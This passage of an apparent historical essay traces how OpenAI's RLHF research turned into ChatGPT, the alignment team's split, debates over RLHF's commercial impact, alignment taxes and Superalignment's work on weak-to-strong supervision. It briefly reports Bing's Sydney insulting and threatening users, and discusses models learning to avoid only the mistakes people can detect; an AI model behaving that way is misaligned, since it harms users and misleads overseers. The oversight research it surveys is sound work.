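Schulman thought the chat format also made the labels better. He described the InstructGPT task as completing a text "in a nice or helpful way", which he considered poorly defined and confusing for the model and the labelers. People already had a sense of how a helpful robot should behave, so their judgments gave ChatGPT a more coherent personality. Their judgments also led it to often begin answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Nobody had explicitly put that phrase in, but the human raters ranked it highly, Leike told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history for MIT Technology Review.

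The chat models were also better at recognizing what they did not know. In an example OpenAI published with the launch, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come.

OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that, even after training, ChatGPT still gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct them, and human examples could make the problem worse. If a trainer wrote a correct answer using knowledge the model lacked, the model could learn to answer confidently when it should admit ignorance.

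OpenAI also blamed the chatbot's wordiness on trainers who preferred longer answers and on overoptimization. It cited the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues and a 2022 study of overoptimization by Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Schulman and Hilton, who both worked on ChatGPT, had been studying one of RLHF's main weaknesses.

The ChatGPT credits fit Schulman's account. They list 87 people without giving their roles, but the order seems to follow areas of work. Schulman comes first in what looks like a core group of 12. Of those 12, only he and Hilton had co-written the InstructGPT paper, and both had worked on WebGPT. A run of 13 names further down includes Lowe and Leike. Eleven of those 13 also appear in the GPT-4 credits, under a heading for foundational work on RLHF and InstructGPT. This suggests that Schulman's group built the chatbot and that much of the work it drew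 on came from the practical side of the alignment team.

### The launch

OpenAI almost did not release ChatGPT. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues decided in the fall of 2022 to shelve the chatbot and focus on tools for particular fields. They changed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off an AI boom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

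Early testers were divided. According to The Verge (2024), Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that about 10% of them used it every day. Two testers, both startup founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. With two weeks left in November, Schulman made the final decision to launch on the last day of the month, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans.

OpenAI called the release a research preview. Fedus told Heaven that the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT, because it used the same language model and much the same fine-tuning as the existing InstructGPT models. ChatGPT inherited InstructGPT's data and methods, and the team also used InstructGPT as a standard for deciding whether to release it. Schulman said the team's biggest worry was that the model made things up. But InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so he thought ChatGPT could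 be released if it was more factual and safer than they were. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit better, and they went ahead.

Accounts differ on how much of the company took part. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" before the launch. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realize the launch had happened. Both could be true if people tested the model without knowing when it would come out, but Leike's "everybody" was probably not literal. The same passage describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

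### How the practical work left the alignment team

The alignment team already had one group working on current models and another on future problems. Lowe described this split to Arize in early 2023 and said that his colleagues in the second group had written a paper on training language models to critique, a step toward scalable oversight.

That July, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked whether OpenAI still had an alignment team. Leike called its two halves practical alignment and scalable alignment, and said the practical half had focused heavily on GPT-4. His description of the split closely matches Lowe's, even though the two men led different kinds of work and spoke months apart. It also fits Christiano's recollection that the production effort had split off under Lowe by 2021, so the team had divided well before ChatGPT.

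Leike said that after the launch, ChatGPT became a big product that needed a lot of work on RLHF and on the models themselves, and that the alignment team "was never the place to do it." By July, many other teams were doing what had once been practical alignment, which Leike called a very large project involving "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds". The alignment team's former scalable half had basically become Superalignment, the new team he led with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

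Leike's number was a guess, which he gave while recruiting for a team he wanted to distinguish from product work. He still called product work really important. The name Superalignment was meant to show that his team studied a future problem, but he hoped its techniques would also help align GPT-5, because the researchers would then learn whether they were doing anything useful.

The handover seems to have taken several months. In mid-March 2023, Fortune (2023) still described Lowe as co-leading OpenAI's alignment team, and Lowe was answering reporters' questions about the fine-tuning of GPT-4. Leike was also still involved with the product. That month he talked to Heaven about how to stop users from tricking ChatGPT into misbehaving and described the months since launch as "trying to catch up".

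This catching up explains much of the growth. Millions of people were now testing the chatbot's limits, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that its popularity had turned known problems into critical ones. Staff went through the worst outputs users had found and added the tricks that had worked to the training data. They also had chatbots attack one another to find new tricks. This work never ends, because each new model brings new faults and each fix has to work for everyone who uses the product.

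### The growth of post-training

The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* give a rough picture of how large the work had become by March 2023. They place human-feedback training in a section called "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", with Schulman as overall lead. Barret Zoph, another of the 12 people at the top of the ChatGPT credits, was the overall training lead. Leike and Lowe, who had led the whole InstructGPT project, were now co-leads for alignment, one part of the larger effort under Schulman.

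The section names about 70 different people. Ten of them had co-written the InstructGPT paper, including six of the 23 core contributors. Some may have contributed only a little data, so the count doesn't measure the size of a team, but it shows how many newcomers were now using a method that a handful of researchers had developed a few years before.

The job titles had changed too. The GPT-4 report credited two product managers for human data, an operations manager, and engineers who led work on the systems for collecting it. Other people led work on the reward model, refusals and the "data flywheel". The InstructGPT paper had described a research project with about 40 contractors. The GPT-4 credits look more like those of an industrial operation, which supports Leike's claim that a research team was the wrong place for the work.

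By the time of his interview with Patel, Schulman led the post-training team. He agreed with Patel that the current version of GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points higher than the original, and said that most of the gain came from post-training. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 100 points means that people should prefer the newer version in about 64% of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64

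He attributed this to many separate improvements, including more and better data, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting feedback. These improvements add up, and a company can pursue more of them by hiring more people. Post-training was therefore a good use of a growing budget, whether or not anyone learned from it how to align a more capable system.

Zoph became OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training, according to Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), a notice for a talk he gave with Schulman. The notice describes ChatGPT's development from early prototypes into "a large-scale product and research effort".

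### Where the InstructGPT authors went

The table shows where the paper's 20 authors appear in the credits for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in later records. The first nine rows are the primary authors. The last column draws on OpenAI's credits for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, on news reports, and on llmpeople, an unofficial directory of AI researchers and the weakest of these sources. A dash in that column means that the o1 credits do not list the person, who may or may not have left OpenAI.

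| Author | In ChatGPT credits (2022) | Role in GPT-4 credits (2023) | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Ouyang | Yes | Led collection of instruction-following data | – |
| Jeff Wu | No | Training data; foundational RLHF work | – |
| Xu Jiang | No | Not listed | – |
| Diogo Almeida | Yes | Training data; tests of instruction following | – |
| Carroll Wainwright | Yes | Led infrastructure for instruction-following data | – |
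| Pamela Mishkin | No | Led evaluations of economic impact and overreliance | – |
| Paul Christiano | No | Not listed | Left in 2021; Alignment Research Center |
| Jan Leike | Yes | Alignment co-lead | Superalignment co-lead, 2023; Anthropic, 2024 |
| Ryan Lowe | Yes | Alignment co-lead | – |
| Chong Zhang | No | Co-led refusals and model safety | Safety research on o1 |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Yes | Led launch safety; co-led the system card | A safety lead on o1 |
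| Katarina Slama | Yes | Foundational RLHF work | UK AI Security Institute, according to llmpeople |
| Alex Ray | No | Not listed | – |
| John Schulman | Yes | Overall lead, reinforcement learning and alignment | Anthropic, 2024; Thinking Machines, 2025 |
| Jacob Hilton | Yes | Not listed | – |
| Fraser Kelton | No | Not listed | – |
| Luke Miller | No | Not listed | – |
| Maddie Simens | No | Design lead | – |
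| Amanda Askell | No | Not listed | Anthropic by 2022 |
| Peter Welinder | No | Additional contributions | – |

Nine of the 20 worked on ChatGPT, and 13 on GPT-4. The clearest moves into product training were by Ouyang and Wainwright, both primary authors, who later led the data work for GPT-4's instruction following. Zhang and Agarwal took on the safety of released models and were still working on it for o1. These people kept working on much the same problems as the organization grew.

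Leike is the only author these records show doing long-horizon work at OpenAI after the handover. But the table almost certainly understates how many authors did long-horizon research, because product credits list people who worked on products. A researcher who spent 2023 on debate or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) might not appear at all, or might appear only for earlier work. Wu, for example, was the first author of the book-summarizing project, OpenAI's main attempt at tasks that people could not easily judge. The GPT-4 credits list him for training data and for foundational work on RLHF, but don't show what else he was doing.

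Credits also don't show how people divided their time. Leike was credited on GPT-4 in the same year that he started Superalignment, and a credit could mean a year's work or a week's advice. Authorship of the InstructGPT paper is also a poor guide to who was on the alignment team, since its authors included Simens, who later led design for GPT-4's release.

The departures are also hard to interpret. Three of the five authors with a known later employer outside OpenAI went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. This does not establish that the product drove alignment researchers away, because Askell and Christiano had left before InstructGPT became the default model, and Schulman, who joined Anthropic in August 2024 according to Fortune (2024), had led the product work himself. By then only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained, according to a TechCrunch count cited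 in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*.

People who built post-training also left OpenAI. Schulman soon moved on to Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). He was still its chief scientist in January 2026, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that month that Zoph and Luke Metz, who had both worked on ChatGPT and cofounded the startup, were returning to OpenAI. Zoph left again in June after a job that involved selling to businesses, according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026). Because the product's own leaders moved so often, an alignment researcher's departure is weak evidence of how product work affected the alignment team.

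### Absorbed, divided or outgrown?

By mid-2023, OpenAI had absorbed RLHF. Many of its teams were using the technique and no longer needed the inventors to run it. The company had also absorbed the daily work of practical alignment, along with some of the people who did it. The alignment team as a whole was not absorbed, because the scalable half kept its research questions and took them into Superalignment.

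Applied and longer-term work had already separated by 2021, when OpenAI's main AI product was an API for developers, so ChatGPT did not cause the split. After ChatGPT, the practical work moved out of the alignment team altogether.

Product training outgrew the alignment team. It became too large, and too dependent on data operations and constant updates, to fit within a research team. Leike said this, and the GPT-4 credits support his account. Lowe and Leike had run the whole InstructGPT project, but within about a year they were leading one part of an effort several times its size.

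The change put the researchers who stayed with long-horizon problems at a disadvantage. In 2022 their team could point to a technique that the company was selling and their own colleagues ran. By July 2023 other teams ran it, so Superalignment's claim on OpenAI's resources depended more on the company's promises than on its product's need for the team's work.

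## How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and would others have built it anyway?

RLHF could give the alignment team bargaining power only if OpenAI's products needed it. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He was answering people who thought RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making AI systems profitable.

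Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this, because he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

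Christiano gave three other reasons for the chatbot's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users, while its earlier models were for developers. Anyone could easily try it. And the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or how good GPT-3 already was. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

### Two models from the same base

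Habryka's comparison with GPT-3 omits a large improvement in the base model. ChatGPT started from GPT-3.5, so some of the improvement came before any human feedback. Two other models built on GPT-3.5 allow a closer test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. It released text-davinci-003 on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

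Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the supervised model with the RLHF model. Scale had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in the result. It asked both models to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, the supervised model was right 91.6% of the time and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the supervised model's, and about the same as the supervised model's with examples. The RLHF model was also much better at rhyming, and wordier. Asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average, while the supervised model wrote 23.

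RLHF therefore helped most when someone typed a bare request, as most chatbot users do, and less when a developer knew how to write a prompt. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested six models on 21 datasets of language understanding and found that RLHF made answers more human-like but hurt performance on some tasks. Leike, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), wrote that text-davinci-003 did better on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

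Christiano said the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between the two models. Most of these results fit that, but text-davinci-002 is a poor proxy for a model without human feedback. It was trained on examples written by people and on model outputs that labelers had given the top score of 7 out of 7, so it had already learned from human judgments. The comparison mainly tests what the reward model and PPO added, and it may not isolate even their effect, because OpenAI warned that its models could also differ in their training data.

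Selecting a model's best outputs and training on them seems to capture some of the benefit of RLHF without PPO. This may be part of why RLHF made a bigger difference in the InstructGPT paper, where the supervised model had learned only from written examples.

### What the chat format added

Only two days separated text-davinci-003 from ChatGPT, so nobody can compare how the public responded to each. But text-davinci-002 had been available since the spring of 2022 without attracting comparable attention. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, thought the excitement was mainly about a free and convenient chat interface. She guessed that a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompting would have seemed about as impressive to a journalist or an investor. Another participant in the discussion disagreed. He had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly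 better at dialogue the day it came out.

Both could be right, because OpenAI changed the training data along with the interface. Fedus told Heaven that adding conversational data "had a big positive impact on ChatGPT". That supports Christiano's view that training for conversation mattered, but it doesn't show whether the data would have worked as well without reinforcement learning.

Patel asked Schulman in 2024 whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made "something decently close", but probably not with a single round of training on text written by people, because a model has trouble fitting even excellent text perfectly. He said they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which would have taken real work and "looks a bit more like RL". Schulman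 also thought that text-davinci-003 in a chat window would have come decently close, but that it was less accurate about facts and its own limits.

Schulman led the project, so his opinion deserves a lot of weight. He agreed with Christiano that OpenAI could have come close without reinforcement learning. But the alternative he described still depended on people repeatedly correcting the model's output, which is more than Christiano's phrase "supervised learning on good dialogs" suggests.

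### Was Sydney a chatbot without RLHF?

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot code-named Sydney to its Bing search engine. Sydney argued with users, insulted them and sometimes threatened them. Habryka saw this as new evidence for his side. He believed Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product he called "economically unviable".

Habryka was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The evidence is circumstantial. Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. A Microsoft manager's long public account of the chatbot's safety work mentioned fine-tuning and automatic classifiers but not reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training. Jacob Roach, a reporter for the technology site Digital Trends, thought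 the warning had proved right, since Microsoft soon had to limit the length of conversations. At the start of March, a Microsoft executive listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the changes in a Bing update, which suggests that Microsoft began using RLHF, or used it more, after the launch.

None of this directly establishes that the launch version had no RLHF. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft may instead have tried to put an existing RLHF model on top of a newer base model, and that this didn't work. In that case, Sydney would be an example of RLHF failing because a company transferred it carelessly. Branwen's guess is more likely, but it is unconfirmed.

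Even if Branwen was right, Sydney was a poor test of supervised training. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of them had PPO-style RLHF either. Microsoft had also rushed, and had connected Sydney to live web search, so users could post text online for it to find and react to. Habryka doubted that bad data was the whole problem. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft was using RLHF by March, so his prediction never got a clean test.

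The episode did suggest that ordinary benchmarks could understate RLHF's effect. Another participant guessed that RLHF helps a model only modestly in giving good answers but more in avoiding bad ones. Accuracy on Yelp reviews is a poor guide to what a chatbot will do when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. A large company may care more about those failures than about average quality, and may hold back a product because of them. This is the best argument for Habryka's view, though Sydney supports it only weakly.

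### Supervised and preference training after ChatGPT

*LIMA* (2023), by researchers mostly at Meta, used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its model's answers as equal to or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. The two models had different base models, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it does show that a small set of good examples can be enough to train a competitive model. *LIMA* also reports that the model was less robust than commercial ones and that a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer, which fits the guess that supervised training falls short mainly on the worst cases.

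Many other supervised chatbots of 2023 are weaker evidence for Christiano than they seem. Alpaca and Vicuna had only supervised training, but their training data included answers from models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Alpaca learned from answers generated by text-davinci-003, and Vicuna from conversations users had with ChatGPT.

There is a common explanation for why preference training should beat imitation. As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one, so a reward model can aim higher than the written examples do. This advantage comes from the comparisons, and a developer can use comparisons without PPO. A 2023 method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on them directly, with this loss:

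loss = −log σ(β × log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The formula is the reward model's loss with r replaced by β × log(π / π_ref), so an answer's score reflects how much more likely the model has become to write it. If β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 5 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one, the scores differ by 1 and the loss is about 0.31. Training lowers the loss by making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers.

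In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Lambert, who has used DPO to train several open models, estimated that it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Ivison and colleagues where better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. It recommends PPO mainly when the comparisons cover too few kinds of answers, or when developers want the model to go beyond those answers. OpenAI had much less preference data in 2022 than developers of open models have now, so PPO may have helped it more than these figures suggest.

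*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) compared preference-training methods on two benchmarks of chat ability. Every method improved on the starting model, and their scores were often close. On one benchmark, DPO won 24.60% of comparisons and the best method won 25.15%. Meta had already trained the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on human preferences, so the experiment shows that further preference training helps, but not how far supervised training alone could have gone.

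These results shift credit from reinforcement learning to the comparison data and the base model. Lambert thinks, as OpenAI did of InstructGPT, that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, though he leaves open whether newer, large-scale reinforcement learning also teaches new ones. But DPO doesn't show that OpenAI could have managed without the alignment team's research. The DPO paper derives its method from the RLHF objective, including the reward and drift penalty, and it came six years after Christiano and colleagues showed that learning from comparisons was practical.

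### Would someone else have built it?

Before ChatGPT, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that companies would fund preference learning without help from safety researchers. He thought they would most likely use better preference learning to model consumers just well enough to make products people would want or advertisements people would click on. He expected this to help companies release technology faster but do little to prevent human extinction. Since industry would fund the work anyway, he thought safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. Critch accepted that preference learning helps with alignment, but he didn't think alignment was the main obstacle to human survival.

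Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, came to a different conclusion in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3 seemed to have a good deal of medical knowledge, yet a sick person could not easily get its best advice. Cotra wanted researchers to work on such gaps now, especially where a model might have more knowledge than the people training it. In one setup, which she called sandwiching, the model's knowledge falls between that of laypeople and that of experts. The laypeople try to train it to do as well as the experts could, using any tools except the experts' help, and the experts then check the result.

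Cotra considered the objection that a profit-seeking company would do something close to this anyway. She answered that a company would take the easiest route to a good product, such as hiring doctors to write the training data. She wanted general methods that would still work when nobody knew enough to write the data.

By that standard, industry had reason to fund most of the work on InstructGPT, because the labelers could usually judge the answers themselves. Summarizing whole books came closer to what Cotra wanted. Critch's argument is therefore strong for plain RLHF and much weaker for scalable oversight, which had no immediate commercial use.

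But a commercial motive does not determine when a company will act on it. Habryka pointed out that well over a year had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (in fact more than two), and that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Even in 2023 the main users of RLHF were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and DeepMind had helped invent the method. The commercial case may therefore not have been obvious to companies with no connection to the inventors.

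Christiano replied that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that his team had simply done it before it mattered much commercially. For ChatGPT, he thought Schulman's team would likely have developed RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka countered that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had forcefully argued that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

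Schulman's account supports Christiano on the main point. He told Patel that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3 to see what they could do with language models. They already had PPO, and WebGPT had given them experience with human feedback, so they very probably would not have left GPT-3.5 as a text completer for long. But they also inherited the alignment team's dataset and years of lessons about labeling, and without these they would probably have finished later.

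In an interview summarized in *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, Schulman said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the field was held back by not knowing what would work, which complicates the idea that the work was inevitable. A published demonstration gives everyone that knowledge, so the first team to show that a method works may speed up its competitors, even if one of them would have found it eventually.

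Developing RLHF early was valuable only if someone used the extra time. Christiano had expected next steps such as debate to produce interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work hadn't had much impact. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models.

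### How many weeks did ChatGPT cost?

Habryka's $10 billion was a rough estimate. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about half depending on the year, and that products explained half of that variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he thought was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

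Christiano had objected that if people gave every important cause this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later conceded that when effects are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

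Once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment, Christiano said he would probably accept the estimate of an extra $10 billion, which was only 2% to 5% of the total. He thought such an increase could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole sped up AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment did. Another participant thought Habryka's totals were much too high and put the large companies' combined spending nearer to $50 billion. If so, an extra $10 billion is less plausible, but it would have had a larger effect.

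All of these numbers are guesses about the effect of the whole release. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which would make it responsible for at least four to eight weeks. On Christiano's view, RLHF accounts for only a small part of one to four weeks, since a supervised chatbot would have had nearly the same effect. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought critics had a better case against safety researchers for helping to train language models at all.

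Habryka was more worried that Microsoft and Google had joined the race. He considered them less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and he expected regulation to be harder once both had committed to AI. An estimate in weeks may not account for this kind of harm.

Christiano also argued that slowing AI by keeping it less useful would backfire, because people would underestimate the technology for longer and then invest faster once they discovered their mistake. He thought most of the effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so a delay long before that point would gain little. This is plausible if researchers could not have made good use of the delay, but less convincing if governments or companies could have used those months to prepare.

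### What this means for the team's bargaining power

If Habryka was right, the alignment team had created something worth billions that few other people could supply. That would have given it a strong claim on OpenAI's resources, but its work would also have done the most to speed up AI. If Christiano was right that supervised training was nearly as good, the team had little leverage and did little harm. Defenders of RLHF research therefore can't easily claim both that it gave the team a lot of influence and that it hardly sped up AI.

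The harm done by RLHF depends on how soon anyone else in the industry would have built something similar, but the alignment team's leverage depended on whether OpenAI had other people who could do the work. In early 2021 it had few, so the team was hard to replace. By late 2022, Schulman's group was training ChatGPT with the same methods. RLHF was still valuable to OpenAI, probably more for reliability than for raw ability, but the company no longer depended on the alignment team for it.

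## Did commercial value protect the long-horizon research?

The argument that commercial value protected the long-horizon research is that developing a technique customers want gives researchers influence with the executives who assign staff and computing power. It also gives them continued access to the company's best models, which outsiders cannot retrain or inspect. The researchers can then use some of these resources to work on problems that no customer has yet.

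Leike made a version of this argument to Filan in July 2023, saying that RLHF had made models much more valuable and so made it more attractive for AI companies to invest in "the kind of research that produces these kinds of techniques". That is a reason for a company to fund more work like RLHF, but less clearly a reason to fund research with no product use. Leike's own analysis of what alignment costs helps explain why.

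### Three alignment taxes

Leike divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay he wrote soon after ChatGPT's launch. The performance tax is the aligned model's loss of ability compared with an unaligned one. The development tax is what the company spends on aligning the model, including researchers' time, labelers' pay and computing power. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a base model and having a version aligned well enough to release.

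Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when answering requests, to do as well as the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks and one on the rest, it writes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task on average, a tax of 30%. (Leike put this second case at 40%, apparently because he included the answer the model would have written anyway.)

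Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this tax did not depend on the model's size, so a company could spread it over a larger and more valuable model. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the essay, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code.

The performance tax was negative for most customers, meaning that the training made the model more useful to them. It made InstructGPT somewhat worse at academic tests, but a base model is hard to use because it isn't trained to help. Leike thought most customers would probably prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used much more computing power on the base model's answers. Customers were paying for a model that did what they asked, and the training produced one. A company that cared only about revenue would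 therefore have accepted the other two taxes.

Alignment work does not always have this advantage. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and more users, though Leike noted that the products differed in other ways too. He thought that in a competitive market even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive, since customers of a language-model API can easily switch suppliers.

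### Why scalable oversight was harder to sell

Scalable oversight has a development tax from the start because someone has to build and run the AI assistants. It improves a product only where labelers would otherwise misjudge the answers. In July 2023, Leike told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could still mostly judge ChatGPT's answers because its tasks were not that complex. If so, better oversight would have changed few of the labels used to train it.

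Programming was a partial exception. People often miss bugs, and it is much easier to confirm a bug that an AI assistant has pointed out than to find one. But Leike told Filan that in preliminary experiments at OpenAI, people who could not program didn't know what questions to ask when they tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help.

Customers would not see some of the benefits. Leike told Wiblin that RLHF trains a model to avoid the mistakes people would find, and that the model might learn to avoid only those. He wanted a model that avoids everything it knows to be a mistake. The two models would behave identically whenever people could check their work, so a customer comparing them would have no reason to pay more for the one Leike wanted.

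The Superalignment team's plan was even further from the market. It aimed to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that the system could be trusted, and give it most of the remaining work. Leike thought such a system could bear a very large performance tax because it would be used inside the company and wouldn't have to compete with other products. If the computing cost of automated alignment research is 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%.

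This made the plan more practical technically, but it also meant the team had nothing to sell until the plan worked. Leike said the team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for alignment research but found it was not smart enough to be very useful. In the meantime, OpenAI would have to fund the work because its leaders thought the problem was important.

### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI's leaders pledged to spend 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date" on aligning superintelligence over four years. Leike told Wiblin that "secured" included both the computing power OpenAI could already use and what it had ordered. He called the pledge the largest single investment in alignment so far, and thought it might exceed all the others combined. It was meant to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough that the company could still train new frontier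 models.

The team wanted this much computing power because it planned to use it to align models. It could run an assistant many times to get a better critique of an answer, or use one model to examine every part of another. If it succeeded in automating alignment research, it could run more automated researchers by adding processors.

Leike made two other points that matter for the later dispute. He said the computing power was for solving the problem, and another team that was good at scaling up methods might use much of it. He also said his own team did not yet have a method ready to run at scale and still had to learn how to use so much computing power wisely. If the team found a good use for more, he was confident it could make a strong case for getting it. He argued that the commitment showed OpenAI was serious because nobody had forced the company to make it.

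The team had about 20 people in July 2023. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and probably no more than 100 over the four years. He wanted to know within two years which techniques could align an automated researcher, and to have mostly built it after three. That left about a year to use it to work on superintelligence.

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, announced a $10 million Superalignment grant program for outside researchers. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students.

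We can't tell from the pledge alone whether OpenAI was responding to RLHF's success or to Sutskever. OpenAI made the pledge about seven months after launching ChatGPT, which fits the protection argument. But Sutskever had also just decided to work on alignment, and as a founder he had more influence than most research leaders. What happened when the team tried to use the resources is a better test.

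### What the team found

The team's best-known result was about supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. Nobody could test this with people and a superhuman AI, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model to stand in for the people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Then they measured how far the strong model rose above its teacher:

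performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 90% right if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% right after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A score of zero would mean that the strong model did no better than the weak model.

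On language-understanding tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the weaker model's labels. This raised the recovery to nearly 80% and brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5.

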